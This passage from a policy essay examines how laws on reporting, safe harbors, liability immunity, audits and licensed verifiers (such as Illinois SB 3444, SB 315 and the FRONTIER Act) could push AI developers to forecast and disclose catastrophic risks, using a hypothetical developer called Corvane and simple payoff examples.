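These cases suggest a further problem with confidential reports, which is that nobody outside the agency can notice when it ignores one. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes sending information about risks to other developers and independent experts as well as to governments. Developers would receive it only if they contributed their own, and commercially sensitive details about upcoming models would go only to governments. Other developers or experts could then act even if the regulator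 didn't, though rivals might also learn how far ahead a competitor was. The proposal also covers near misses, which most laws on AI incidents leave out.

### Protecting forecasts made in good faith

A safe harbor could stop plaintiffs from using a forecast as evidence against the company that made it. Securities law already gives companies one for some financial predictions. The EPA's amnesty suggests that limiting penalties can bring out information that a legal duty alone did not. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a NASA-run system have also generally escaped penalties from the aviation regulator, and they have filed well over a million reports. But both programs covered things that had already happened, and neither protected anyone from lawsuits by victims.

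Judges have mostly refused to create such protection themselves. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee, and the Ninth Circuit wouldn't let the company withhold them. It reasoned that companies have enough other reasons to review safety, such as avoiding accidents and lawsuits. That reasoning is plausible for a ship's safety committee, but less so for forecasts of catastrophe, which Corvane has little business reason to make.

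The example of the $5 study shows why a safe harbor may not be enough. When disclosure was mandatory and only companies that knew of a danger had to pay $40 in damages, studying yielded $75 and not studying yielded $90. If a safe harbor removes the damages, studying yields $85, so the company still does better by not studying. If courts also impose a duty to test, making companies pay when they sell a dangerous product without studying it, not studying yields only $80, and the company does the study.

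It could also protect careless work. Corvane might ask one junior employee for an estimate, receive "0.1%", and use the protected number to justify a release. A narrower rule would protect the forecast only if Corvane had used a reasonable method and sent the result to a regulator. Corvane would still be liable for what it did next. A plaintiff couldn't use the 30% estimate to prove what Corvane knew, but could still argue that releasing the model was negligent. This rule would lead to more forecasts, but some plaintiffs would lose cases that they would win today.

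### Immunity for publishing safety documents

Some bills would protect the developer itself, not just its forecasts. Senator Cynthia Lummis's *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would make developers immune from civil liability for errors that occur when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, uses their AI to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish a description of the model's testing and limitations, along with the instructions that shape its behavior. They could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

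The bill would get information to people who can act on it, because developers would have to tell professionals about known failures. A doctor who knows that a model misses a certain kind of stroke can order a scan. But the incentive to look for new failures is weak, because the deadline for disclosing them starts only when the developer discovers them. A developer that discovers a new and material way for its model to fail has 30 days to update its documents, and after that it loses immunity for any harm the delay causes. The bill also requires developers to describe their testing at least as rigorously as their peers do, but that is a low standard if the peers are lax. As of August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as introduced.

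An Illinois General Assembly bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), went much further. A developer would not be liable for 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon, unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To keep this immunity, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on the model. But these conditions would not apply if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated. The bill would therefore require more work from a developer that predicted a new danger, though the word "reasonably" limits when a developer could avoid that work by predicting none.

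Immunity can also remove the reason to fix a danger. Suppose strangers suffer all the harm from a product, so it sells for the same price whether or not it is dangerous. A company that discovers a danger can fix it for $30 or pay $40 in damages, so it fixes the product. With immunity, it saves $30 by doing nothing. The exception for recklessness would help if a court considered that decision reckless, but not if the company had merely been careless.

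OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444, which critics called unusually permissive, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill missed its deadlines, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. In Congress, by contrast, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which aims to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

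### Letting outsiders look

Six weeks after SB 3444 stalled, Illinois enacted a different law, SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles the California and New York laws but adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditors will check whether a developer has complied, so an audit may not produce a forecast if the developer's framework never promised one.

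*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, would go beyond compliance by requiring the largest developers to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, including for models used only internally. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That comparison requires an estimate of the risk, so the bill would in effect require a forecast from someone other than the developer.

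The verifier would have access to unredacted records and to staff, and would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. If new capabilities invalidated an earlier favorable finding, the verifier would have seven days to say so. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. The public would get a redacted version of the regular reports. This proposal does more than the other four to get a forecast to someone with the power to act.

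Developers would choose their own verifiers, so they could drop strict ones, as Vale allegedly did with auditors who threatened to withhold its certificates. The bill tries to counter this by putting the verifier's license at risk. A verifier could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to look hard for problems and record what they find, which lawsuits tend to discourage developers from doing.

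Industry groups doubt anyone can do this job consistently yet. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to the Illinois audits because they would make private companies reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The objection applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act because judging whether safeguards are adequate takes more discretion than checking whether a company kept its promises. Fathom, an organization that supports the bill, sees an advantage in letting licensed verifiers compete and improve their methods instead of writing one method into law.

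The bill would also weaken some existing rules by overriding much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. SB 53 bans developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere, including in interviews. The bill instead penalizes false or misleading statements in particular documents, such as a developer's registration with the Commerce Department and the reports that the largest developers must file after each outside assessment. In the reports that developers publish with new models, it bans only misleading statements that they "knowingly" make. A developer that hadn't looked for a danger before publishing such a report could use that as a defense, which would fail if the government proved wilful blindness.

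The bill's prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as still pending in committee. Senators were negotiating a separate bill, but Stan reports that they disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

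Outside verifiers would still depend on what developers write down. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that without records made at the time, oversight begins too late. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to keep the materials that support each assessment for five years, but it doesn't list predictions of future capabilities among the things a safety framework must cover. If Corvane's safety lead had given her 30% estimate only in conversation, a verifier would learn of it only by asking her, and only if she still worked there and remembered it.
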